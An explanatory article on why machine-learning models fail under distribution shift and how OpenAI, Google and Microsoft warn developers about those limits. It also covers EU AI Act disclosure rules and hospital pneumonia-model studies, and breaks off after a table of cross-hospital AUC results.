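# Why machine-learning components fail outside their training distribution, and how providers warn developers about it

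## Training distributions and why errors rise outside them

A machine-learning component is a trained model used as part of a larger product, such as the spam filter in a mail program, the software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, or the language model behind a chat window. Engineers collect example inputs with the right outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the examples well. Nobody writes out the rules the model follows, and this procedure doesn't guarantee a sensible output for an input unlike the examples.

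Language model providers warn developers, the people and firms that build products on their models, about failures outside the training distribution. The warnings appear in guides, terms of use and model cards, which are documents that describe a model's intended use, data, performance and limits. Providers list typical failures such as irrelevant text, inaccurate text, and offensive text produced because the preceding text was offensive. The causes of these failures are mostly statistical and predate language models.

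### Fitting a model and testing it

Fitting a model starts with a loss, a number that measures how bad one output is, given the right answer. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate. An algorithm repeatedly changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average loss on the training examples. In practice engineers use a loss smoother than this 0-or-1 loss, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, which gives the algorithm no direction to follow. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes two averages. The empirical risk is the average loss over the training examples, and the risk is the average loss over the whole population those examples came from. Engineers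 want to lower the risk, but they never have the whole population, so they lower the empirical risk and hope that the risk falls too.

Both averages give common cases more weight than rare ones. The weights come from the training distribution, which describes how likely different inputs and correct outputs are to occur in the data. Mistakes on a kind of input that makes up one in ten thousand examples add almost nothing to the average, so correcting them barely improves the fit. An input that never occurs has zero weight, so the model's output for it has no effect on the average.

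A model could reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so engineers hold some examples back and test on those. If the held-out examples are n independent draws from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate is off by t or more to at most 2e^(−2nt²). With 1,000 examples and a margin of five percentage points, that limit is about 1.3%. The guarantee covers only later inputs from the same distribution as the test. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality does not hold between two different distributions, so the standard error bound fails too. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, concludes that a system's error can be arbitrarily large if the training data poorly covered most of the inputs it meets in operation.

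*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on an office mailbox and then installed at home, where it may classify many private messages as spam. Testing the filter on a million held-out office messages would measure its error rate on office mail to within a fraction of a percentage point, but would leave its error rate on private mail unknown.

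A held-out test can also mislead from the start. The textbook gives a first-hand account of a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it asked university students to donate blood instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by their differences in age, hormone levels or diet, and would have passed any held-out test drawn from the same samples. Patients and healthy older men would not have differed as much in these ways. Relying on such differences is a learned shortcut, of a kind also seen in hospital models.

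### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs and correct outputs that a model encounters in use. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terms for it. They found half a dozen names for the general idea and one paper that defined the same term in two incompatible ways. Their scheme splits the joint probability of an input x and its correct output y into parts and classifies shifts by which part has changed.

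Sometimes the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data contained no images like it.

In prior probability shift, or label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not. Suppose a model diagnoses flu from fever and cough, and that year-round, 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have both symptoms. In a winter month when 30% of patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has a 77% chance of having it. In a summer month when 2% have flu, the chance is 14%. A model fitted in winter will therefore diagnose flu far too often in summer.

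The correct answer for the same input can also change, which is called concept shift. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. A translation system trained on text from one region will pick the wrong word in another, even if that text was carefully prepared.

Engineers can address covariate shift by giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. This requires samples of both the training inputs and the new ones. Every kind of new input must also have had some chance of appearing in training, because otherwise its weight would be infinite. Addressing concept shift usually requires new labelled examples. Moreno-Torres and colleagues judged cases in which the inputs and the right answers change together impossible to solve at the time.

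No method works without some assumption about what can change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an absurd example in which everything people called a cat becomes a dog overnight, and vice versa, while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the change by inspecting the pictures.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases from group A and 60% of cases from group B. Group A makes up 90% of both the training data and the held-out test set, so overall accuracy on the test is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. A developer then puts the model into a product where group A makes up only 40% of cases, and accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%. The error rate roughly triples, from 8.5% to 26%, even though the model and its accuracy on each group haven't changed.

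Fitting a model normally produces gaps like this. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. Errors rise when the rare cases become common. This is the most manageable form of the problem, because a developer who knew the accuracy for each group and the mix of cases in the new product could have forecast the 74%. The overall figure of 91.5% is not enough to make that forecast. If the new product's cases include a group C that was in neither the training data nor the test, the developer has no accuracy figure for it to use in the calculation.

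The other example concerns inputs that training did not cover at all. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. The line with the smallest average squared error is y = x − 1/6. Its slope is the covariance of x and x², which is 1/12, divided by the variance of x, which is also 1/12. Its intercept is the mean of x², 1/3, minus the mean of x, 1/2. Between 0 and 1, the line is off by 1/12 in the middle and by at most 1/6, at the two ends. At x = 3 it predicts 2.83 when the true value is 9, an error 37 times the largest one inside the interval. More training examples from the interval would not help, because they would only bring the fitted line closer to y = x − 1/6.

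A parabola would have fitted perfectly and stayed correct at x = 3. But someone has to choose the parabola, and examples from between 0 and 1 are not enough to determine that choice, because infinitely many curves match x² on that interval and differ from it elsewhere.

Neural networks are far more flexible than a line, but this flexibility helps much less outside the training range than inside it. A common simple kind, the ReLU network, consists of units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. When the network's input is a single number, its graph is a chain of straight pieces joined at bends. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with networks of twelve units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error within the training range fell about eightfold, from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number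 of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data improved the placement of the bends. Past the last bend, the graph continues as a single straight line, however large the input becomes.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a two-layer network under idealised training (infinite width, infinitesimal steps) converges to a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, the outputs of ordinary networks began to straighten almost immediately outside the training data, and the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well when the training data extended in every direction, but often got even these wrong when it covered only some directions.

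Rocha and colleagues take this success as a sign that any model is right outside its training distribution only where its internal form matches the process that generated the data. Experiments on small networks cannot establish a claim about all models, but this one accounts for both the line and the parabola. They also tested networks with GELU, a smoother unit, and found that these diverged from the target on both sides too.

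*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) found that models extrapolate on a substantial share of ordinary datasets. It gives the example of a model that recommends treatment for a patient older than anyone in its training set.

### A ceiling on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how bad things can get for classifiers with two possible answers. Write S for the training distribution, T for the distribution in use, and h for the model. The model comes from some class, meaning all the models that the fitting procedure could have picked, such as all straight-line classifiers. Then

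εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A model's error in use is at most its error on the training distribution, plus half the divergence between that distribution and the one in use, plus the lowest combined error on both distributions that any one model in the class could reach.

The divergence d depends on how often two models in the class disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on the inputs met in use. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of models. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error rates on S and T that any single model in the class achieves.

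The proof compares h with that best joint model, h*. Wherever h makes a mistake in use, either h* makes the same mistake or the two models disagree, so the error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on training inputs by at most half the divergence. On training inputs, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

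The case of the swapped cats and dogs shows why the bound needs λ. The pictures have not changed, so the divergence is zero. But a model's accuracy before the swap becomes its error rate after it, so the two error rates add up to 1. This holds for every model, so λ is 1, and the bound correctly allows any error rate.

The bound is an upper limit, often far above the actual error. If the task in the example of groups A and B has two possible answers, and the class contains two models that agree on all of A and disagree on all of B, those models disagree on 10% of the training inputs and 60% of the inputs in use. Half the divergence is therefore 50 percentage points, and the bound is 8.5% + 50% + λ, or at least 58.5%, while the actual error was 26%. The bound must hold for every model in the class, so it allows for the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most between training and use. The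 model in the product may have a much lower error than the bound allows.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged this when they tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using classifiers that learned to tell praise from complaint on one type of product and then had to do it for clothing. For book and DVD reviews, their estimate of the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin flip. The version of the bound for finite samples also adds a margin for estimating that distance. With the 1,600 word features they used and 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each of the two product types, that margin is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theory was still useful for judging which of two data sources was riskier, because training data from more distant products did lead to more errors.

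A developer who builds on somebody else's model cannot compute the bound. The provider may publish something like the training-side error, but estimating the divergence takes samples from both distributions, and the developer has samples from only one. Estimating λ takes correct answers for the inputs met in use. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those answers to estimate λ would not need a classifier trained on other data, and Redko and colleagues mark the bound as containing a term that nobody can estimate. All the impossibility results in their survey concern a learner who has no correct answers from the new distribution. To learn the error rate in a product, a developer has to collect inputs from that product, determine the correct answers, and count the errors.

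### Confidence far from the data

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, and this confidence can rise on unfamiliar inputs. In the simplest case, a logistic model turns an input x into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where w is a weight set during training. With a weight of 2, the model's confidence is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. The formula uses only the input and the weight, so this weight would give 0.99995 at x = 5 even if every training example lay between −1 and 1.

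Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers of any depth also make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. Scaling up almost any input eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where each category's score changes linearly. One score's lead over the others grows without limit, and the confidence in that category tends to 1. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the network, and rescaling the confidences afterwards does not fix the problem.

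Radial basis function networks are an exception because their units respond only near particular stored points, so the network assigns equal confidence to every category once an input is far from all those points. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the result does not apply directly to images, though Hein and colleagues could still produce confident but meaningless predictions from noise images. They also found that training a network to be unsure about noise, which only whoever trains the model can do, lowered its confidence on other unrelated images as well.

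However, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training distribution, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant value, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. If 70% of the training scans were benign, such a network would give a probability of about 0.7 that a very unfamiliar scan was benign. The paper also cites earlier work in which confidence was lower on average for unfamiliar inputs, by enough to help detect them. These findings are compatible with Hein's theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit, because most unfamiliar inputs in practice do not. Low confidence may well be a useful sign of trouble, but high confidence on an unfamiliar input is weak evidence that the answer is right.

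### Language models and the next token

Everything so far also applies to language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's input is the context, meaning all the text so far, and its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, the right answer is the token that came next in the original document. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, books and computer code. To write text, the model produces probabilities for the next token, the software picks one token and adds it to the context, and the process repeats.

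Engineers call the result of this training a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, because many documents, such as exam papers, list one question after another. The training favors true, relevant or polite text only as far as those qualities help predict what people wrote.

Providers therefore add post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. They train it further on example conversations that show the behaviour they want. Usually they then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers that are scored by human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as running the code. The algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training adjusts the base model's existing parameters, so a lot of what the base model learned remains.

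A modern assistant has more than one training distribution: a very large body of text, and a much smaller set of conversations and tasks that the provider chose for post-training. An out-of-distribution input is one that is absent from a training distribution or very rare in it, so a request can be common on the web but out of distribution for the post-training data. It is debatable whether any input falls outside a collection as large as the web, and rarely seen programming languages are one way to test this. Either way, concept shift occurs over time. When an election changes who holds an office, the correct completion of a sentence naming the officeholder changes too, but the model's parameters do not.

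Two features of next-token prediction make failures harder to notice. First, the probabilities over the vocabulary always add up to 1, so the model produces a next token for any context, however odd. Second, the model's output becomes part of its input. In the original training, the context was text from existing documents, but a few hundred tokens into an answer, much of the context is text the model wrote. If it makes a mistake early on, it continues from text containing that mistake. Reinforcement learning reduces this mismatch because the model trains on its own answers, but only for the kinds of task the provider included.

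## What OpenAI and Google tell developers, and what EU law requires

In its *InstructGPT Model Card* (January 2022), OpenAI told customers that InstructGPT, like any model with machine-learning components, "can only be expected to provide reasonable outputs" when an input resembles its training data. OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's assistants, by post-training its base model GPT-3 on example answers and human rankings. Developers used it through an API, which let their software send text to the model and receive its output.

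### The InstructGPT model card

Model cards go back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. The paper proposed that whoever releases a model should also release a short document on its intended uses, data and performance, with performance reported separately for the conditions that matter in use, such as the sex or skin type of the people in a photograph. The developer in the earlier example of groups A and B needed figures like these. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) for a model that summarizes English text cites the paper as its inspiration.

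The InstructGPT card has the headings but no performance figures, for which OpenAI referred readers to the research paper. OpenAI reported that its labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, significantly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, and that the model did better on public tests of toxicity and truthfulness. It measured the preference on prompts, the texts given to a model as input, that customers had sent through the API. Customers' prompts were also part of the post-training data, so the preference result, like the spam filter's test on held-out office mail, covers only the sort of input the model learned from.

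The card lists seven further limitations, and six of them describe GPT-3. OpenAI said that InstructGPT's limitations were similar and that its new training may have reduced many of them, but didn't say which. GPT-3 sometimes repeats or contradicts itself, loses coherence over long passages, and occasionally produces a sentence or paragraph that doesn't follow from anything before it. It works best in English, and worse in other languages and in English dialects that are rare in its data. It produces stereotyped and prejudiced content, and its behaviour is hard to predict. OpenAI also listed human feedback among the kinds of experience GPT-3 lacks, which fits InstructGPT badly because OpenAI used human feedback to train it.

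OpenAI gave weak evidence for its warning that GPT-3 is not necessarily well calibrated on novel inputs. It cited GPT-3's performance on standard benchmarks, which varies much more than people's does, but uneven scores don't show poor calibration. A model that is right on 95% of questions in one subject and 40% in another is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches those rates, but badly calibrated in the second subject if it gives 95% confidence in both. A developer would want to know whether the model's confidence drops when its accuracy does, because a product can pass low-confidence answers to a person to check, while confident errors go straight to the user.

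The only item specific to InstructGPT is that it follows users' instructions even when this could cause harm. When OpenAI instructed the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The central sentence doesn't cover this failure. Post-training had taught the model to follow instructions, so an offensive instruction can be quite close in form to the training data, and the model fails by following it as trained.

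### What the central sentence asserts

The word "only" makes similarity a necessary but not sufficient condition for expecting reasonable output, so a developer cannot conclude from the sentence that the model will do well on familiar inputs.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that deep neural networks don't fit the usual picture of a system that works well inside certain bounds and poorly outside them. Even on inputs drawn perfectly from the training distribution, celebrated image and speech recognisers failed orders of magnitude more often than the systems engineers normally certify for critical uses. Their performance then declined only gradually as inputs moved further from that distribution. The failure rates date from 2020, and models have improved greatly since. The gradual decline is a more lasting problem for anyone writing a warning, because there may be no clear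 boundary between the inputs a model handles well and those it handles poorly. An accurate warning would then have to give the error rate at various distances from the training data.

That would require a measure of distance, which the card does not provide. *Out of Distribution Detection*, a guide to methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, describes the classic approach of estimating how dense the training data are around a new input. Someone still has to decide how unusual an input must be to count as out of distribution, and the guide calls such decisions somewhat arbitrary. The method also works poorly on inputs with very many dimensions, such as images.

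With text, it is hard even to decide which features should count toward similarity. Suppose a firm in Nairobi had wanted InstructGPT to answer tenants' questions in Swahili. Such questions are ordinary in topic and form, and the web pages used for the base model probably included some Swahili, but the card describes the post-training data as almost entirely English instructions. The sentence in the card doesn't specify which training data it means or whether topic matters more than language, so the firm could not tell from it whether the tenants' questions are "similar" to the training data.

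A warning about unfamiliar inputs also does not cover concept shift, where a question may match the training text word for word and still get an outdated answer.

Customers could not have checked this themselves either, because OpenAI did not publish the data it used. The card named the sources: a filtered version of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), an expanded collection called WebText, two collections of books from the internet, and English Wikipedia. Outsiders can't tell from these names how OpenAI did the filtering or the expansion, and some of the post-training prompts came from other customers.

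The sentence gives no measure of similarity, no error rate and no list of inputs that OpenAI had left untested. OpenAI says it is true of every model with machine-learning components, so it can't help a developer choose between two of them or decide whether one is good enough for a given job. But people who have seen a model do well in a demonstration tend to assume it will do equally well on their own material, and the sentence gives them a good reason not to.

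OpenAI could hardly have made the word "similar" much more precise. Its *Sharing & publication policy* lists questions on which it wanted outside research, including whether anyone can predict the domains and tasks in which large generative models will be robust, and how this relates to the training data. OpenAI would have needed an answer to this question, which it considered open, to replace "similar" with something measurable. But measuring error rates, for example in the twenty most common languages, requires no theory of similarity, only test questions and someone to grade the answers.

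### From approval to advice

In early 2022 the warning was one of several safeguards. OpenAI stated in the card that it reviewed every use case before a customer's product went live and could withdraw access afterwards. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a book for programmers, Tingiris (2021) advised readers to consult OpenAI's safety best practices, partly to improve their chances of approval. The book's example app answered questions only from a file of answers that the developer supplied, and Tingiris expected OpenAI to almost always approve apps of such limited scope.

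According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), from October 2022 developers who complied with the rules no longer had to wait for approval, and from November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI monitored for violations instead. Without the review, developers had to rely on the documentation to judge whether a model suited a product, since there was no longer a reviewer at OpenAI who might notice a mistake.

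OpenAI also used to require some developers to pass the warning on to users. Its *Usage policies* (2023) required consumer products in medicine, finance and law, and products that wrote or summarized news, to tell users that they were dealing with AI and that it had potential limitations. The policies that took effect on November 20, 2026 contain no such rule. They prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, insurance and medicine, without human review. They also require a licensed professional to be appropriately involved when a tool gives tailored advice that requires a licence. At least for the most serious uses, human involvement has replaced the disclaimer, and it is a stronger safeguard if the person has the time and information to catch errors.

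### OpenAI's page in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, its general page for developers, now covers the limits of its models in one paragraph. The paragraph lists hallucinated facts, offensive outputs, bias "and much more", and warns that language models may not suit every use without significant changes. It advises developers to consider whether the model fits their purpose, try it on a wide range of likely inputs to find where its performance drops, and make sure their customers have realistic expectations. Elsewhere, the page recommends that developers attack their own product before release and check whether it wanders off topic. The page therefore still covers all three typical failures: irrelevant, inaccurate and offensive text.

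This page does not mention training data, so it has no counterpart to the central sentence of the 2022 card. OpenAI has also left out the card's remarks on repetition, lost coherence and languages other than English. Some of these omissions are fair, since current models rarely lose coherence the way GPT-3 did. The 2022 card used "calibrated" to warn that the model's confidence might not match its accuracy. In 2026 OpenAI instead asks developers to calibrate their users' expectations, which they can do only after finding out how often the model is wrong on the inputs those users will send.

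Much of the rest of the page gives design advice, some of it more useful than any warning. OpenAI recommends that a human review outputs before they are used wherever possible, above all in high-stakes domains and for computer code. It says reviewers should have the information they need to check the output, such as easy access to the original notes when they are reading a summary. OpenAI also suggests letting users choose from a dropdown list, such as a list of films, instead of typing freely, and answering customers' questions with existing help articles instead of writing new answers. It presents these measures mainly as protection against misuse, but they also deal with unfamiliar inputs. With a list of 500 films, for example, a developer can test every possible input before release, which is impossible with free text.

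OpenAI's page changes slowly. *Safety best practices* (kaeken, 2024), a blogger's summary from January 2024, already lists the moderation tool, the advice to attack one's own product, and human review for high-stakes uses and code. By August 2026 the sample code on OpenAI's page called a model named GPT-5.6, and by late September it called GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime OpenAI had added links on monitoring misaligned behaviour and on users under 18, but had not changed the wording of the paragraph on limitations.

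This fits poorly with a standard that OpenAI helped write. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a set of principles shared with two other language model companies, Cohere and AI21 Labs, calls on providers to document known weaknesses and to include safety advice specific to the model and the use. OpenAI also publishes test results for individual models in documents it calls system cards, so developers have more than the general page. But many of its risk assessments measure how capable a model is in risky areas. In the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025), a reporting scheme hosted by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, OpenAI described a scorecard on which a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. Developers can learn from these ratings that a model may be dangerously capable, but very little about where it will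 get an ordinary task wrong.

OpenAI's guidance for the models themselves also describes errors without reference to training data. OpenAI (2025) distinguishes misreading what the user wants from "execution errors" in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In an execution error, the assistant understands the task but carries it out wrongly, for example by giving an incorrect dose of a medicine. The remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. Sorting errors by consequence and remedy is sensible for a patient given the wrong dose, but it doesn't help a developer predict which medicines the model is likely to get wrong.

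### Google's list and Microsoft's filters

The first limitation that Google Cloud lists for developers who use its Gemini models still concerns the training data. It is "edge cases", which Google defines as unusual, rare or exceptional situations that are poorly represented in the training data. Google warns that in these situations a model may be overconfident, misinterpret the context or produce inappropriate output. This warning is close to OpenAI's 2022 sentence but improves on it by naming overconfidence as a possible result. Developers who read it know not to rely on the model's confidence to flag unfamiliar inputs. Google is no more specific than OpenAI was about which situations are rare.

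Google is more helpful on language. It tells developers that most of its benchmarks and all of its fairness evaluations are in English. In a companion page for people who use Gemini inside its cloud products, Google Cloud narrows this to American English and adds that quality may be lower in other languages and in less common varieties of English. This comes close to a list of untested inputs. A developer in Lagos or Glasgow learns that the fairness results do not cover local English and can plan tests accordingly. But Google gives no figure for how much worse the models do, and "the majority of our benchmarks" could mean 55% or 95%.

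Google's two pages describe hallucination differently. On one, it warns users of its cloud products that Gemini may produce plausible statements that are incorrect, irrelevant or nonsensical, and may invent links to web pages that never existed. On the other, it tells developers that models need context grounded in real information, and in an accurate understanding of the developer's own data, to reduce the chance of such output. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first presents a defect in the product and the second a task for the customer. Someone who read only the second might not realise that a model can invent things even when its context is good. Both pages also attribute poor responses to poor prompts.

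According to Google's developer page, each model has a maximum number of tokens for input and output. Beyond that limit, Google does not apply its safety classifiers, the separate models that screen text for harmful content. A program can count tokens and stop before the limit, but there is no such count for the page's other warning, that an unusual or complex input structure can reduce performance. For specialised uses, Google recommends further training on data from the field, and it insists on meaningful human supervision wherever the output could materially affect somebody's rights.

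Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other models through its Azure cloud, similarly runs both the prompt and the model's answer through classifiers that detect harmful content. It says these filters do not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. It also warns that a developer's API configuration and application design can change the model's outputs and therefore what the filters do. The filters are also machine-learning components, so a developer who adds one to catch a language model's failures is adding a second model with its own training distribution.

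### Why providers don't list the failures

The providers' main defence is that nobody could write the list. OpenAI argued in the card that open-ended systems have "large surface areas for risk", and Google tells developers that the versatility of language models makes unintended outputs hard to predict. Some of OpenAI's experience supports this. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that misuse of its API often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most, and that existing evaluations had limitations.

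Providers cannot list every failure, but that is a poor reason not to publish the error rates they already have or could measure. A table of error rates for 20 languages, 50 tasks and 5 input formats would have 5,000 cells. Estimating each rate to within about three percentage points would take 1,000 graded answers per cell, or 5 million for every new model, and real products would still differ from one another within each cell. A complete table is therefore impractical, but measuring 20 languages on a single mixed set of tasks would take 20,000 graded answers, which the companies that train these models can easily afford.

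A second, stronger defence is that only the developer knows how the product will be used and what inputs its customers will send. Google reminds developers that each use case brings its own considerations, and OpenAI tells them to think about their own customers and those customers' inputs. Even a candid provider can't state the error rate in a product whose inputs it has never seen. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* shows developers how to measure it themselves. Its example tests an app that summarizes transcripts, using real data from users and reference summaries by expert writers. On 1,000 held-out transcripts, the app must score at least 0.40 for word overlap with the reference summaries and at least 80% for coherence. OpenAI then tells developers to keep evaluating, which matters because next year's transcripts may not resemble those in the test.

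Engineers in other fields would recognise this division of labour. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning in products, explains that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system, since accidents often come from unforeseen interactions, wrong assumptions or use outside the specified conditions. Engineers can also build safe systems from unreliable components by adding safety mechanisms around them. On this view, a provider can reasonably sell a component that sometimes fails and leave the product's safety to the firm that designs the product.

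Makers of physical components typically specify a range of operating conditions, such as temperatures between −20 and 60 degrees, which an engineer can check with a thermometer. Language models come with no such range, and no instrument measures whether a prompt is within the training distribution. To judge whether a particular use is out of distribution, somebody needs to know both the application, which only the developer knows, and the training data, which only the provider knows. Providers could help developers judge this by publishing a breakdown of the training text by language, subject and date, with error rates for each, even if they kept the text itself secret.

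### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what a supplier must disclose, and it uses some of the same words differently. Under the Act, a company such as OpenAI is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". A developer who builds a product on that model is also a provider, but of an "AI system", and an organisation that uses the product in its work is a "deployer".

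Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy that the provider tested it against and that deployers can expect, the metrics used, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for the particular groups of people on whom deployers will use it, and give specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training and test data. OpenAI's 2022 sentence would fall well short of this, because it names a circumstance that affects accuracy but doesn't give a level of accuracy.

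Article 53 covers the general-purpose models underneath these systems and requires less. Providers must give documentation to firms that intend to build on the model. It must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system that can incorporate it, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected that data. The list does not include error rates, test results or known weaknesses.

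The 2022 card meets the requirements of Annex XII rather well. It gives the number of parameters for all three sizes of InstructGPT (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion) and names the main sources of its data. OpenAI's 2026 safety page includes neither. The comparison is not quite fair, because Article 53 requires providers to make the documentation available to firms that build on the model, not to the public, so developers may receive more than is published online. The same article separately requires providers to publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the Annex XII documentation, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

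Suppose a firm uses GPT-6 Astra to build a tool that ranks job applications, and sells it to employers. Employment is one of the high-risk areas, so the firm must tell employers how accurate the tool is overall and, where appropriate, for particular groups. It can demand the contents of Annex XII from OpenAI, but these include no accuracy figures, so it has to measure the accuracy itself on real applications. The Act therefore mostly follows the providers' own division of labour. It is right to do so on the statistics, because the firm could not have learned from any OpenAI figure how its tool would do on Portuguese nurses' CVs. It remains unclear how much the general duty in Article 53 adds to the minimum list in Annex XII. A firm could argue that it cannot have a good understanding of a model's limitations without the provider's own error rates by language. A provider could answer that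 the legislators would have listed those rates in Annex XII if they had wanted them, and that Article 53 also protects trade secrets.

Some firms may acquire these duties unexpectedly. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it sells another company's system under its own name, substantially changes it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to screen job applicants could have to supply the documentation it had expected to receive from the chatbot's provider.

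The two sets of duties apply from different dates. Article 53 has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for these models, has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, as Mills reports. Article 13 was to apply to most high-risk systems from that same day, but an amending regulation postponed it. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the tool that ranks job applications, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. Legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines to work from before the requirements took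 effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. In December 2026, the firm with the ranking tool can already insist on OpenAI's documentation, but employers who buy the tool must wait another year before Article 13 entitles them to an accuracy figure.

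## Hospital models used at other hospitals

An accuracy figure, such as the one the EU will require for high-risk systems, helps a buyer only if it holds for the buyer's own cases. Some of the best evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers have run finished models at new hospitals and compared the output with the patients' eventual diagnoses. They have studied two models especially closely, one for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays and one for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

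Most of the results are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.80 means the patient with the disease gets the higher score in about 80 of 100 such pairs, while random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

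Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and the Indiana University network 3,807. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and held back a fifth of the patients from each of the two for testing. The Indiana images served only as an outside test of the pneumonia models. The AUCs were:

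| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's data did clearly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The smaller drops in performance at Indiana could be due to chance, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop.

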